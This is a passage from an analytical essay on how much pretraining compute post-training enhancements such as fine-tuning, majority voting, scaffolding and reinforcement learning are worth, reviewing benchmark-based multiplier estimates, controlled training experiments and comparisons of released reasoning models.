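The survey's largest multipliers come from Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested it on four benchmarks: MATH (secondary-school problems), OCWCourses (university problems in science and mathematics), GSM8K (simpler word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and engineering). The paper also tested majority voting, which generates many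 answers to each question and submits the most common one. On MATH, the 8B and 62B models generated 256 answers per question.

| Score (%) | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B | Minerva 8B with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 33.0 | 56.5 | 16.2 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0 | 39.1 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 43.4 |

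Minerva 8B beats PaLM 540B on MATH and OCWCourses, so these scores put the CEG of fine-tuning above 67 on those two benchmarks. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, even Minerva 62B scores slightly below PaLM 540B, which puts the CEG below 9.

To get exact figures, Davidson and colleagues assumed that PaLM's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They obtained these multipliers:

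| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

The multipliers differ between the benchmarks mostly because the reference curves have different slopes. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's score by almost the same amount on MATH (12.6 points) and GSM8K (12.1 points). But plain PaLM models gain only about 4 points on MATH for every order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, compared with about 29 on GSM8K. The MATH gain is therefore worth more than 3 OOMs, and the GSM8K gain less than half an OOM.

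Half an order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of about 3, not the 5 in the table. Refitting the line to the published scores gives a multiplier of 2.4x for fine-tuning the 8B model on GSM8K and 5x to 6x for the 62B model. The table's other seven entries closely match the 8B model. The table therefore seems to mix two model sizes in its GSM8K figures, which understates the gain from majority voting on that benchmark. For the 8B model, voting raised the multiplier from 2.4x to about 6x, not from 5x to 6x.

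The MATH multipliers also depend on extending the line far beyond the data. PaLM's scores cover less than 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, but a multiplier of 1,200,000 requires 6. That multiplier implies that a plain PaLM model would need about 5 × 10^28 FLOP to match Minerva 8B with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of the estimates "seem implausibly high" and that the relationship may not be a straight line.

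An S-shaped curve is a natural alternative, because scores near zero usually rise slowly at first. Fitting one to the same three PaLM scores gives multipliers of about 190x for fine-tuning and 1,000x with majority voting. Changing the curve alone lowers the majority-voting multiplier by about 3 OOMs. We can't tell which curve is right from three scores below 9%.

A forecaster who wants a single number for fine-tuning would also have to average the four benchmarks. The arithmetic mean of 1,700, 67, 5 and 5 is about 444, and the geometric mean is about 41. The geometric mean is the more natural choice for a sum of OOMs because it averages the logarithms. The two means differ by about 1 OOM, as much as the whole post-training term in some forecasts. With majority voting included, they are about 300,000 and 675 respectively. The geometric mean also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included.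 Without MATH, it falls from 41 to 12 for fine-tuning.

The multiplier also varies with model size. On GSM8K, PaLM 540B scored 56.5% and Minerva 540B scored 58.8%, a gain worth only about 1.2x on the fitted line. The difference in fine-tuning may explain this more than size does, because the 540B model received 26 billion tokens of further training and the 8B model received 164 billion. Either way, the small model's multiplier would have poorly predicted the large model's.

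### Products of several steps

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, has the highest multiplier in the survey apart from Minerva's. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning based on human preferences. Human judges measured progress by comparing each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

On this measure, fine-tuning improved results more than a 30x increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130x increase. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two to get a CEG of more than 3,900, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. No single comparison showed a gain that large, since the largest GPT-3 model compared was about 130 times the size of the smallest. Multiplying the steps is valid only if the second gain is measured against the same reference curve as the first. A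 better prompt had also helped more than a 130x increase in size, and including that step would have brought the product above 500,000.

The reinforcement learning was also designed to improve exactly this measure, the judges' preferences, which is why Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. On three other benchmarks, covering truthfulness and summarising, the smallest InstructGPT model beat the largest plain GPT-3, which gives a CEG above 130. On many standard language benchmarks, there was little or no gain. Depending on the test, the same training was worth 3.6 OOMs, more than 2.1 OOMs, or little or nothing. Forecasters might reasonably include the largest figure when predicting how much people will like using a chatbot, but they should not include it when predicting the chatbot's scientific ability.

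Even when researchers combine several techniques, some of them may contribute nothing. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for competitive programming, generates many candidate programs and submits ten of them. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with about 1 billion parameters. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, it solved the following shares of the problems:

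| Technique added | Problems solved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | – |
| Training on filling in hidden text | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering (adjusting how confident predictions are) | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Problem tags and difficulty ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Labelling solutions as correct or incorrect | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD, a way of learning selectively from solutions | 12.4% | +1.8 |
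| Grouping programs that behave alike | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Three of the six steps slightly lowered the score, and two of the others account for the whole net gain. Some of the small changes may be noise, and a step that lowers the score might still help a later one, but counting six separate improvements would clearly mislead. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the first and last systems. A model with about 300 million parameters and all six techniques solved 7.5% of the problems, more than the larger model solved with none of them. The larger model took about 6 times as much training compute, so the CEG of the six techniques together was more than 6.

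Generating more candidates made a bigger difference. With the other techniques in place, the small model with a million candidates per problem beat a 9B model with a thousand. This implies a CEG of more than 100, but the small model needed 1,000 times as many candidates.

### Missing reference models

In two of the survey's 13 estimates, the plain and enhanced models came from different families, so differences in design or training data may have affected the result. These estimates were for Toolformer and Orca, a 13B model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, for an estimated CEG of 10, but Davidson and colleagues had to guess ChatGPT's training compute. Researchers are also more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model when their enhanced model does better, so the survey probably missed many weaker results.

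Some tasks have no reference model because a language model of any size can't browse the web or run a program on its own. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for many agents, even when the improvement was obvious. For example, Parsel, which breaks a programming problem into small functions and tests combinations of them, solved 25.5% of the problems on one benchmark, while earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead. The resulting multiplier would be relative to the simpler agent, so a forecaster could not add it directly to one measured against a plain model.

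A larger model can sometimes replace scaffolding. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained plain models to match the performance of models with scaffolding. Plain models of the same size always fell short, but larger models, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption about the limits of shallow computation, some scaffolds can carry out searches that plain models with short chains of thought cannot. For those searches, no amount of extra training compute would be equivalent to the scaffold.

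Better models may also need less elaborate scaffolding. *Lita* (2025) finds that a minimal set of tools is enough for modern models to solve a variety of coding benchmarks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports results consistent with the idea that stronger models increasingly work out useful procedures for themselves, and so benefit less from a developer's scaffolding. If so, a newer model would already have part of the gain that LATS brought to GPT-3.5.

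### From individual estimates to a total

Combinations of enhancements had the highest multipliers in the survey. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in concluding from this that enhancements combine well, because they doubted each of the estimates and suspected diminishing returns.

Lifland and colleagues tried to allow for this. First, they guessed what each technique would be worth on an "average task", usually by scaling down gains that had appeared on only a few kinds of test. Their estimates were about 3x for chain of thought, 1.5x for majority voting, 20x for LATS and 30x for InstructGPT. They then gave each technique an exponent for how well it combined with earlier ones. Solved examples were worth 26x and chain of thought 3x, with an exponent of 0.5, so together they were worth

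26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45

instead of 78. In terms of OOMs, an exponent of 0.5 means counting half of the second gain.

Lifland and colleagues used a similar rule to combine the five categories of enhancement. The largest gain counts in full, the next is raised to the power of 0.6, the one after that to the power of 0.6², and so on. By October 2023, the gains had reached 169x for data, 161x for solution choice, 45x for prompting, 44x for scaffolding and 16x for tools. Multiplying these gives about 860 million, while the discounted total is about 45,000. They considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible in place of 0.6, and across that range the total runs from about 1,200 to 2.4 million. Growth in the total ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year.

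There was very little evidence for choosing among these values. In one case, on HotpotQA, a test that requires information from several documents, the agent methods ReAct and LATS were worth about 4x and 400x separately and about 1,850x together, slightly more than the product of the two. But these figures depend on a straight line drawn through the scores of just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Despite these problems, Davidson and colleagues argue that the estimates are informative in aggregate, and conclude that post-training enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise require 1 or 2 OOMs more pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later gave a central estimate of about 10x for reasoning training, which is in the same range. Combining many estimates reduces the effect of random errors, but doesn't remove bias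 that all the estimates share, such as bias from the tendency to publish favourable comparisons. The survey is good evidence that an enhancement can be worth 1 OOM or more on a suitable task, but much weaker evidence that a typical enhancement is worth that much across all tasks.

Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the measure itself. They describe their totals as full of guesswork and recommend that future research focus mainly on trends in raw performance. To find out how enhancements combine, they propose running the same benchmarks on one base model with different combinations of techniques.

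## Controlled training experiments

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time and keep the data, tuning and tests the same. This avoids much of the guesswork involved in estimating multipliers from published benchmark results. But training is expensive, so the models are usually far smaller than commercial ones, and the most thorough experiments cover only pretraining.

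### Pretraining changes, alone and combined

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older or rival version and tried several learning rates for each. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on web text, the lowest that every version could reach.

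No single component doubled efficiency. Rescaling the network's internal signals before rather than after each processing step made training 1.87x more efficient. AdamW, the usual method for adjusting parameters, was 1.67x more efficient than an older method. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order, improved efficiency by 1.44x, and a newer activation function (the formula that transforms signals inside the network) improved it by 1.17x. The schedule for lowering the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5%.

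The researchers also built an LSTM and a 2017-style transformer with older versions of four components. If the separate gains multiplied, their product would equal the modern transformer's total gain over each of these models.

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured gain (fitted curves) | Measured gain (individual runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-style to modern transformer | 3.55x | 1.33x | 2.7x |
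| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7x | 7.9x | 5.9x |

The main result is a combined gain of 7.9x, estimated from curves fitted to models of several sizes. That is 0.90 orders of magnitude (OOMs), about a third less than the 1.34 OOMs predicted by adding the separate gains. The shortfall depends on the comparison and the method. For the four newer transformer components, it is more than three quarters of the predicted OOMs when estimated from the fitted curves, but only about a fifth when estimated from individual runs.

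Forecasters should not apply this one-third discount to post-training multipliers, because the experiment measured the loss from removing a component from a finished model. Suppose that two components are worth 0.1 OOMs each when added separately to an old design, but 0.5 OOMs together, because each works well only with the other. Removing either one from the finished model then loses 0.4 OOMs. The two losses add up to 0.8 OOMs, which is more than the 0.5 OOMs the components provide together, while the two separate gains add up to only 0.2 OOMs. Most multipliers in the survey by Davidson and colleagues come from adding a technique to a plain model, so multiplying them would understate the combined gain if the techniques depend on each other in this way, and overstate it if they overlap.

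### An advantage that grows with compute

To test whether these gains depend on scale, the researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They fitted a scaling law to each architecture, using the same value for the unpredictable part of the loss. The exponent α, which determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

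An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The two architectures' scaling exponents imply that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) almost doubles with each tenfold increase in LSTM compute. Treating the 7.9x gain as constant would therefore understate it by a factor of almost 4 after a 100-fold increase. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the newer components mostly shifted the curve without making it much steeper.

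Extending the curves to about 10^22 FLOP, in line with the compute trend for notable AI models in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012. Two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude: the switch from LSTMs to transformers (352x) and a better balance between model size and training data (3.7x). Both matter more at higher compute, so a developer using little compute would have seen much less progress over the same period.

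The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as transformers. The steeper transformer curve is therefore better established than any multiplier for a frontier model. The experiments did not vary the training data or include any post-training.

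Because this gap grows, the same series of models can show 63% yearly progress against LSTMs and none against a standard transformer. This assumes that all the models in the series use the same modern design and that their compute budgets grow 4.1x a year.

The paper finds no progress against the standard transformer partly because it assumes a constant gain of 2x, taken from earlier studies, for the mixture-of-experts design. The models in the series use this design, which runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP, both increasing with compute. If those studies are right, the models would also improve relative to a standard transformer.

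A post-training technique's compute multiplier could stay roughly constant as pretraining compute increases, like those of the newer transformer components, or it could grow, like that of the transformer itself. To find out which, researchers have to apply the technique to base models trained with different amounts of compute.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip) to study how performance rises during reinforcement learning. They trained an 8B model mostly on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

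R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

Some training methods raised the score at which the model leveled off, while others only helped it reach that ceiling sooner. A compute multiplier can't always describe a higher ceiling. Suppose one method levels off at 52% and another at 61%. No amount of extra reinforcement learning would get the first method to 55%, so no multiplier on reinforcement learning compute would make the two equal at that score. A better base model might still make up the difference. Training on smaller batches of problems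 sometimes looked better at first but led to a lower ceiling, so relying on a short test would have meant choosing the wrong method.

Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. It had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8B model and overtook the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This suggests that a better base model improves performance at every level of reinforcement learning compute, but the two models differ in design as well as size. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of pretraining compute to future work.

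### Larger models in one family

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made a cleaner comparison of sizes. They applied the same reinforcement learning method to seven models in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems. The share of test problems that a model failed, L, followed

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

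where N is the number of parameters, C is again the compute used for reinforcement learning, and E(N) sets the starting level. The value k(N) is the rate at which failures fall as compute increases, and works like the exponent α in the scaling law for loss.

The rate increased with model size, but not indefinitely:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here K_max is the highest possible rate, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. Most of the increase in the rate came before 32B, so the curves become steeper from small to medium-sized models and are nearly parallel among the largest. At equal compute, the 32B model started out ahead of the 72B model because each training step took less compute, which let it take more steps. The same equations fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

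Tan and colleagues' equation has no ceiling and Khatri and colleagues' does, but the two kinds of curve can look almost the same in the middle of a training run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a single model of the training process can produce approximations of both. They also fitted both curves to their own runs and found that how well the curves predicted later training depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. A good fit within a run is therefore weak evidence about much larger runs.

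Comparing model sizes within one family also leaves the effect of pretraining unclear. A larger model usually takes more pretraining compute, so its better results might come from its size, from lower loss or from both. To separate the two, researchers have to pretrain the models themselves.

### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran controlled training experiments with chess. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and a program can check every move, so it was practical to repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions to chess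 puzzles.

The reinforcement learning experiments used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started from different points in pretraining, for 36 combinations in total. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the share solved at the first attempt followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each additional order of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute.

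Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest reference amount, the rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the number of pretraining tokens affected this rate more than the number of parameters did.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then gave each one the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster.

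Neither experiment shows that the law would hold for a frontier model. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight-line trend must eventually end, and the slopes already looked smaller on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to that limit. Shen and colleagues describe the law as a local trend and warn that the chess figures are not predictions for language models.

A steeper curve also doesn't always mean a larger compute-equivalent gain. In a hypothetical example, reinforcement learning adds 10 points to a small model's score and 16 points to a large model's. If, without it, each OOM of pretraining adds 10 points for small models and 20 for large ones, reinforcement learning is worth 1 OOM for the small model but only 0.8 OOMs for the large one. To know whether the multiplier grows with scale, we need the curves both with and without reinforcement learning.

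### Model size or relevant data

Larger models do not always gain more from reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1B and 4B parameters from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. They then applied reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining, running it until scores stopped improving. On the MATH benchmark, the 4B model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it improved no more than the 1B model did.

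Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the 1B model's pretraining had a much bigger effect, substantially increasing the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the extra text increased compute by only about 20%, while the 4B model used about four times as much compute as the original 1B model.

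These results fit the chess experiments, where the amount of pretraining data influenced the slope more than model size did. They also show that two base models with the same pretraining compute could gain very different amounts from the same reinforcement learning. This is a problem for any function that gives a post-training multiplier at each level of compute. To use such a function, a forecaster would need developers to hold the mix of pretraining data fixed, or would have to predict how it will change.

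Bansal and colleagues measured the final improvement in points, while Tan and colleagues measured how fast failures fell during training. The results are therefore consistent even if larger models learned faster in the Tan study and gained no more in the Bansal study. Neither measure is a CEG in pretraining compute.

### Abilities that appear earlier

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues studied abilities that appear abruptly as language models improve. They found that fine-tuning on a task could make an ability appear in less capable models than prompting alone could. Later experiments found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, although some base models were too weak to benefit.

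After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, Bansal and colleagues' 1B model solved about 2% of the GSM8K maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score to about 18%. However, when reinforcement learning began after 4 billion to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs with different random starting conditions did not improve at all. The 18% comes from runs that did improve, so a developer could not rely on reaching it at that stage.

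*Technical Report* (2025) describes a failure in a more practical setting, in which Qwen2.5 models of several sizes were trained to write Q, a specialised programming language. Reinforcement learning further improved the larger models but did not help the 1.5B model, whose scores usually fell.

One reason to expect a threshold is that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never succeeds. Bansal and colleagues found that base models that more often solved a problem in at least one of several attempts tended to score higher after reinforcement learning.

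A multiplier measured near such a threshold probably won't apply to other models. Below the threshold, reinforcement learning may not help at all. Just above it, an enhanced model may solve many problems while plain models of similar size solve almost none, so the reference curve is nearly flat and the multiplier is very large. The multiplier may fall again if larger plain models learn the task on their own.

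### Fine-tuning on examples

The evidence on supervised fine-tuning suggests a larger role for the dataset. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 235B parameters and Llama models from 1B to 8B. They used four datasets, including one on security and one on customer support, from customers of Baseten, the AI company where they work.

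Among the ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, loss after fine-tuning fell with model size along a power law that levelled off. The curve was steeper when O'Neill and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters than when they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA still achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

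Tripling the number of fresh examples also lowered the loss in every experiment on models with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, but the benefit depended mostly on the dataset, not the size of the model. In the main experiments, the choice of dataset explained 69–88% of the variation in how much fine-tuning improved the loss. A forecaster can therefore infer little about the fine-tuning multiplier for one dataset from the multiplier for another, even with the same base model.

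Converting these results to a CEG would also require actual task scores. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss usually meant better answers among versions of one model trained in the same way, but loss was not a reliable guide to answer quality across model families. Training repeatedly on the same examples could also weaken a model's ability to follow general instructions, which a score on the target task would not measure.

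### Overlap between techniques

Khatri and colleagues found a clear case of overlapping post-training improvements. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of a basic training method from 52% to 61%. They then combined this change with several others in a method called ScaleRL, which also had a ceiling of 61%. When they removed the more precise arithmetic from ScaleRL, the 8B model did about as well as before.

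The change improved the basic method a lot but the complete one hardly at all, probably because other parts of ScaleRL prevented the same instability. Adding up the gains from individual changes to the basic method would therefore overestimate their combined gain. This is the reverse of the example in which two pretraining components work well only together. The overlap also depended on the base model, since removing the precise arithmetic made Llama 4 Scout worse.

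The gains from reinforcement learning can also overlap with the gains from generating many answers and choosing one. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning consistently increased the share of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt. But for the larger models, the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts barely changed, and sometimes fell slightly. Extra pretraining often improved the 16-attempt success rate more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

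Cheng and colleagues found an even stronger contrast with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, models often solved more problems than the base model at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. If a developer generates many answers and can reliably pick out a correct one, adding reinforcement learning could therefore bring no further improvement, or even make the result worse. Multiplying the separate CEGs of reinforcement learning and generating many answers would count the same improvement twice.

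This overlap is not universal. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen3-14B rarely solved, reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the model's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model improved both its first-attempt and best-of-32 scores. When they fine-tuned the model on examples first, reinforcement learning improved the first-attempt score but reduced the best-of-32 score. The order and combination of training stages can thus determine whether a later technique still helps.

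Fine-tuning may also change how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve like Khatri and colleagues', but lets the ceiling depend on the amount of earlier fine-tuning. More fine-tuning raises the starting score, but if the example solutions are poor or too few, it can reduce the later gain and lower the final ceiling. A separate multiplier for each stage would not capture this trade-off.

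### Gains on other tasks

Controlled experiments also show that some gains transfer poorly. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 maths problems with the same reinforcement learning method. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training helped with coding but did not improve its performance on every kind of task.

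Tan and colleagues found steady gains on maths tests of varying difficulty, marginal gains in coding and science, and worse performance by larger models on a logic puzzle. A larger base model may therefore gain more from reinforcement learning on the trained task but less on another task. In a forecast, the multiplier for mathematical ability might grow with scale while the multiplier for logic puzzles falls below 1.

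These experiments used a narrow range of training problems, most of which had answers that a program could check. Commercial developers can train on many more kinds of tasks, which might make the gains broader. But training on those tasks would be a different enhancement, and researchers would have to measure its multiplier separately.

### Dividing the training budget

Reinforcement learning uses compute that could have gone to pretraining, so its net benefit depends on how much pretraining is given up. Shen and colleagues used their chess law to find the best split between the two for budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. As the budget increased, the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%.

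If reinforcement learning gets 28% of the budget, pretraining gets 72%, which is 0.14 OOMs less than the full budget. That is a small loss if reinforcement learning is worth a full OOM. A forecaster who assigns the whole budget to pretraining and then adds the full gain from reinforcement learning counts those 0.14 OOMs twice.

It is uncertain whether the best share for reinforcement learning would keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its calculations the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the total budget grows. The chess law may miss such a decline because it treats the gain from reinforcement learning as a straight line with no ceiling. However, the analytical model is a simplified theory, so its result may not hold for large language models.

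According to Shen and colleagues, a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues found that the gains from post-training can level off as compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning increases. Shen and colleagues suggest that the gains could level off without the two stages conflicting. If the score after reinforcement learning depends on pretraining loss, and further pretraining reduces that loss by less and less, the final score will also improve more slowly.

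### The missing experiment

Forethought's essay concludes that no study clearly shows how the CEG of reinforcement learning depends on training compute. Forethought expects the CEG to depend on scale, mainly because reinforcement learning works badly on weak models, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The chess experiments come closest to measuring this relationship because they include scores before and after reinforcement learning at many levels of pretraining. However, Shen and colleagues fitted a law for the score and did not calculate how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement.

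A direct test would start with a series of base models trained on the same mix of data. Six models spaced half an OOM apart would cover 2.5 OOMs of pretraining compute. Researchers would test each model in four forms: without post-training, with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning, and with both. If the combined gain were about 1 OOM, they could measure its compute multiplier for the four smallest models without extrapolating, because the series would include base models trained with ten times as much compute.

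Comparing the four forms would show how much the two techniques overlap, and comparing the base models would show whether the techniques' multipliers grow. Researchers would also have to decide whether to give every model the same amount of reinforcement learning or to devote the same share of each model's total compute to it. Using the same amount would show how a fixed enhancement works on better models, while using the same share would be closer to what a developer with a growing budget would do.

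The tests would need to include tasks unlike the training problems. Forethought thinks generalisation to such tasks is probably the most important benefit of reinforcement learning, but knows of no clear public proposal for measuring it. The result could also change with any of the many choices about data and the stages between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Even a complete experiment would give multipliers for only one recipe, and its 24 trained systems would cost far more than the small pretraining runs behind the 7.9x result.

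## Comparisons between released models

Companies have trained and released models far larger than those in any public controlled experiment. When two of these models differ mainly in their post-training, outsiders can give both the same tests and estimate the gain from post-training. But companies rarely disclose how much compute they used or what else they changed.

### Placing o1 on a curve

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI studied o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They asked how much more pretraining compute its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed to match it:

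1. They collected training compute and benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these scores, which served as the reference curve.
3. They found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.
4. They divided that compute by GPT-4o's training compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was about 9x. Further CEG calculations used the hardest problems in MATH and a mock version of AIME, an American maths competition. They also covered several versions of o1, the later model o3, and a pair of Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

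That range spans two orders of magnitude (OOMs), partly because of the choice of benchmark. With a 64,000-token reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The OpenAI models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

Ho and Berg also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on the other benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of them, but showed essentially no improvement on about 10%. They seemed barely better at writing fiction or guessing a photo's location. Reasoning training suits tasks with answers that are easy to check, and benchmarks tend to have such answers, so the share of real work with no improvement could be higher.

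### Undisclosed starting points

These multipliers depend on comparing each reasoning model with the model it was built from, and OpenAI has not confirmed which models those were. Ho and Berg thought OpenAI might have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho added that OpenAI might have partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5. The choice of starting model greatly affects the measured gain. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public set of tests and results, o3 scores 83.4% on GPQA at its highest reasoning setting, which is 37 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o but only 17 points above GPT-4.1.

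The training compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the reference curve stayed the same, an error that large in GPT-4o's compute could turn a CEG of 9 into anything from 4 to 20. A reference curve that includes such figures is also partly circular, because it interprets benchmark scores using compute estimates that were themselves derived from benchmark scores.

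Ho and Berg assumed that reasoning training had added less than 20% to each model's training compute. That may be too low for o3. Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4. If it also used as many operations, Epoch AI's figures would put o3's training compute about 55% above GPT-4o's. A total gain of 10x would then be 1.55x from extra operations multiplied by about 6.5x from the better method.

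Another problem probably makes the estimates too low. OpenAI improved its pretraining methods from one GPT model to the next, but the reference curve is based on the assumption that the whole increase in scores came from compute. Suppose scores rose by 20 points per OOM and better methods accounted for half of this. Compute alone would add 10 points per OOM, so a 20-point gain from reasoning training would be worth 2 OOMs instead of 1.

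Other companies' models were little help. Ho and Berg had too few data points from Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok to fit a good curve, and no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek had also partly distilled its plain model, V3, from an early version of its reasoning model, R1, so V3 already had some of the gain that a comparison with R1 should measure.

### Longer answers

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so their scores reflect extra inference compute as well as training. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. They assumed that Anthropic had made it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet some reasoning training. Under that assumption, the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off measures the effect of training, and the further improvement with thinking on measures the effect of extra inference compute.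 Each contributed about half of the total gain in orders of magnitude, so if the total is 10x, each contributed a factor of about 3.

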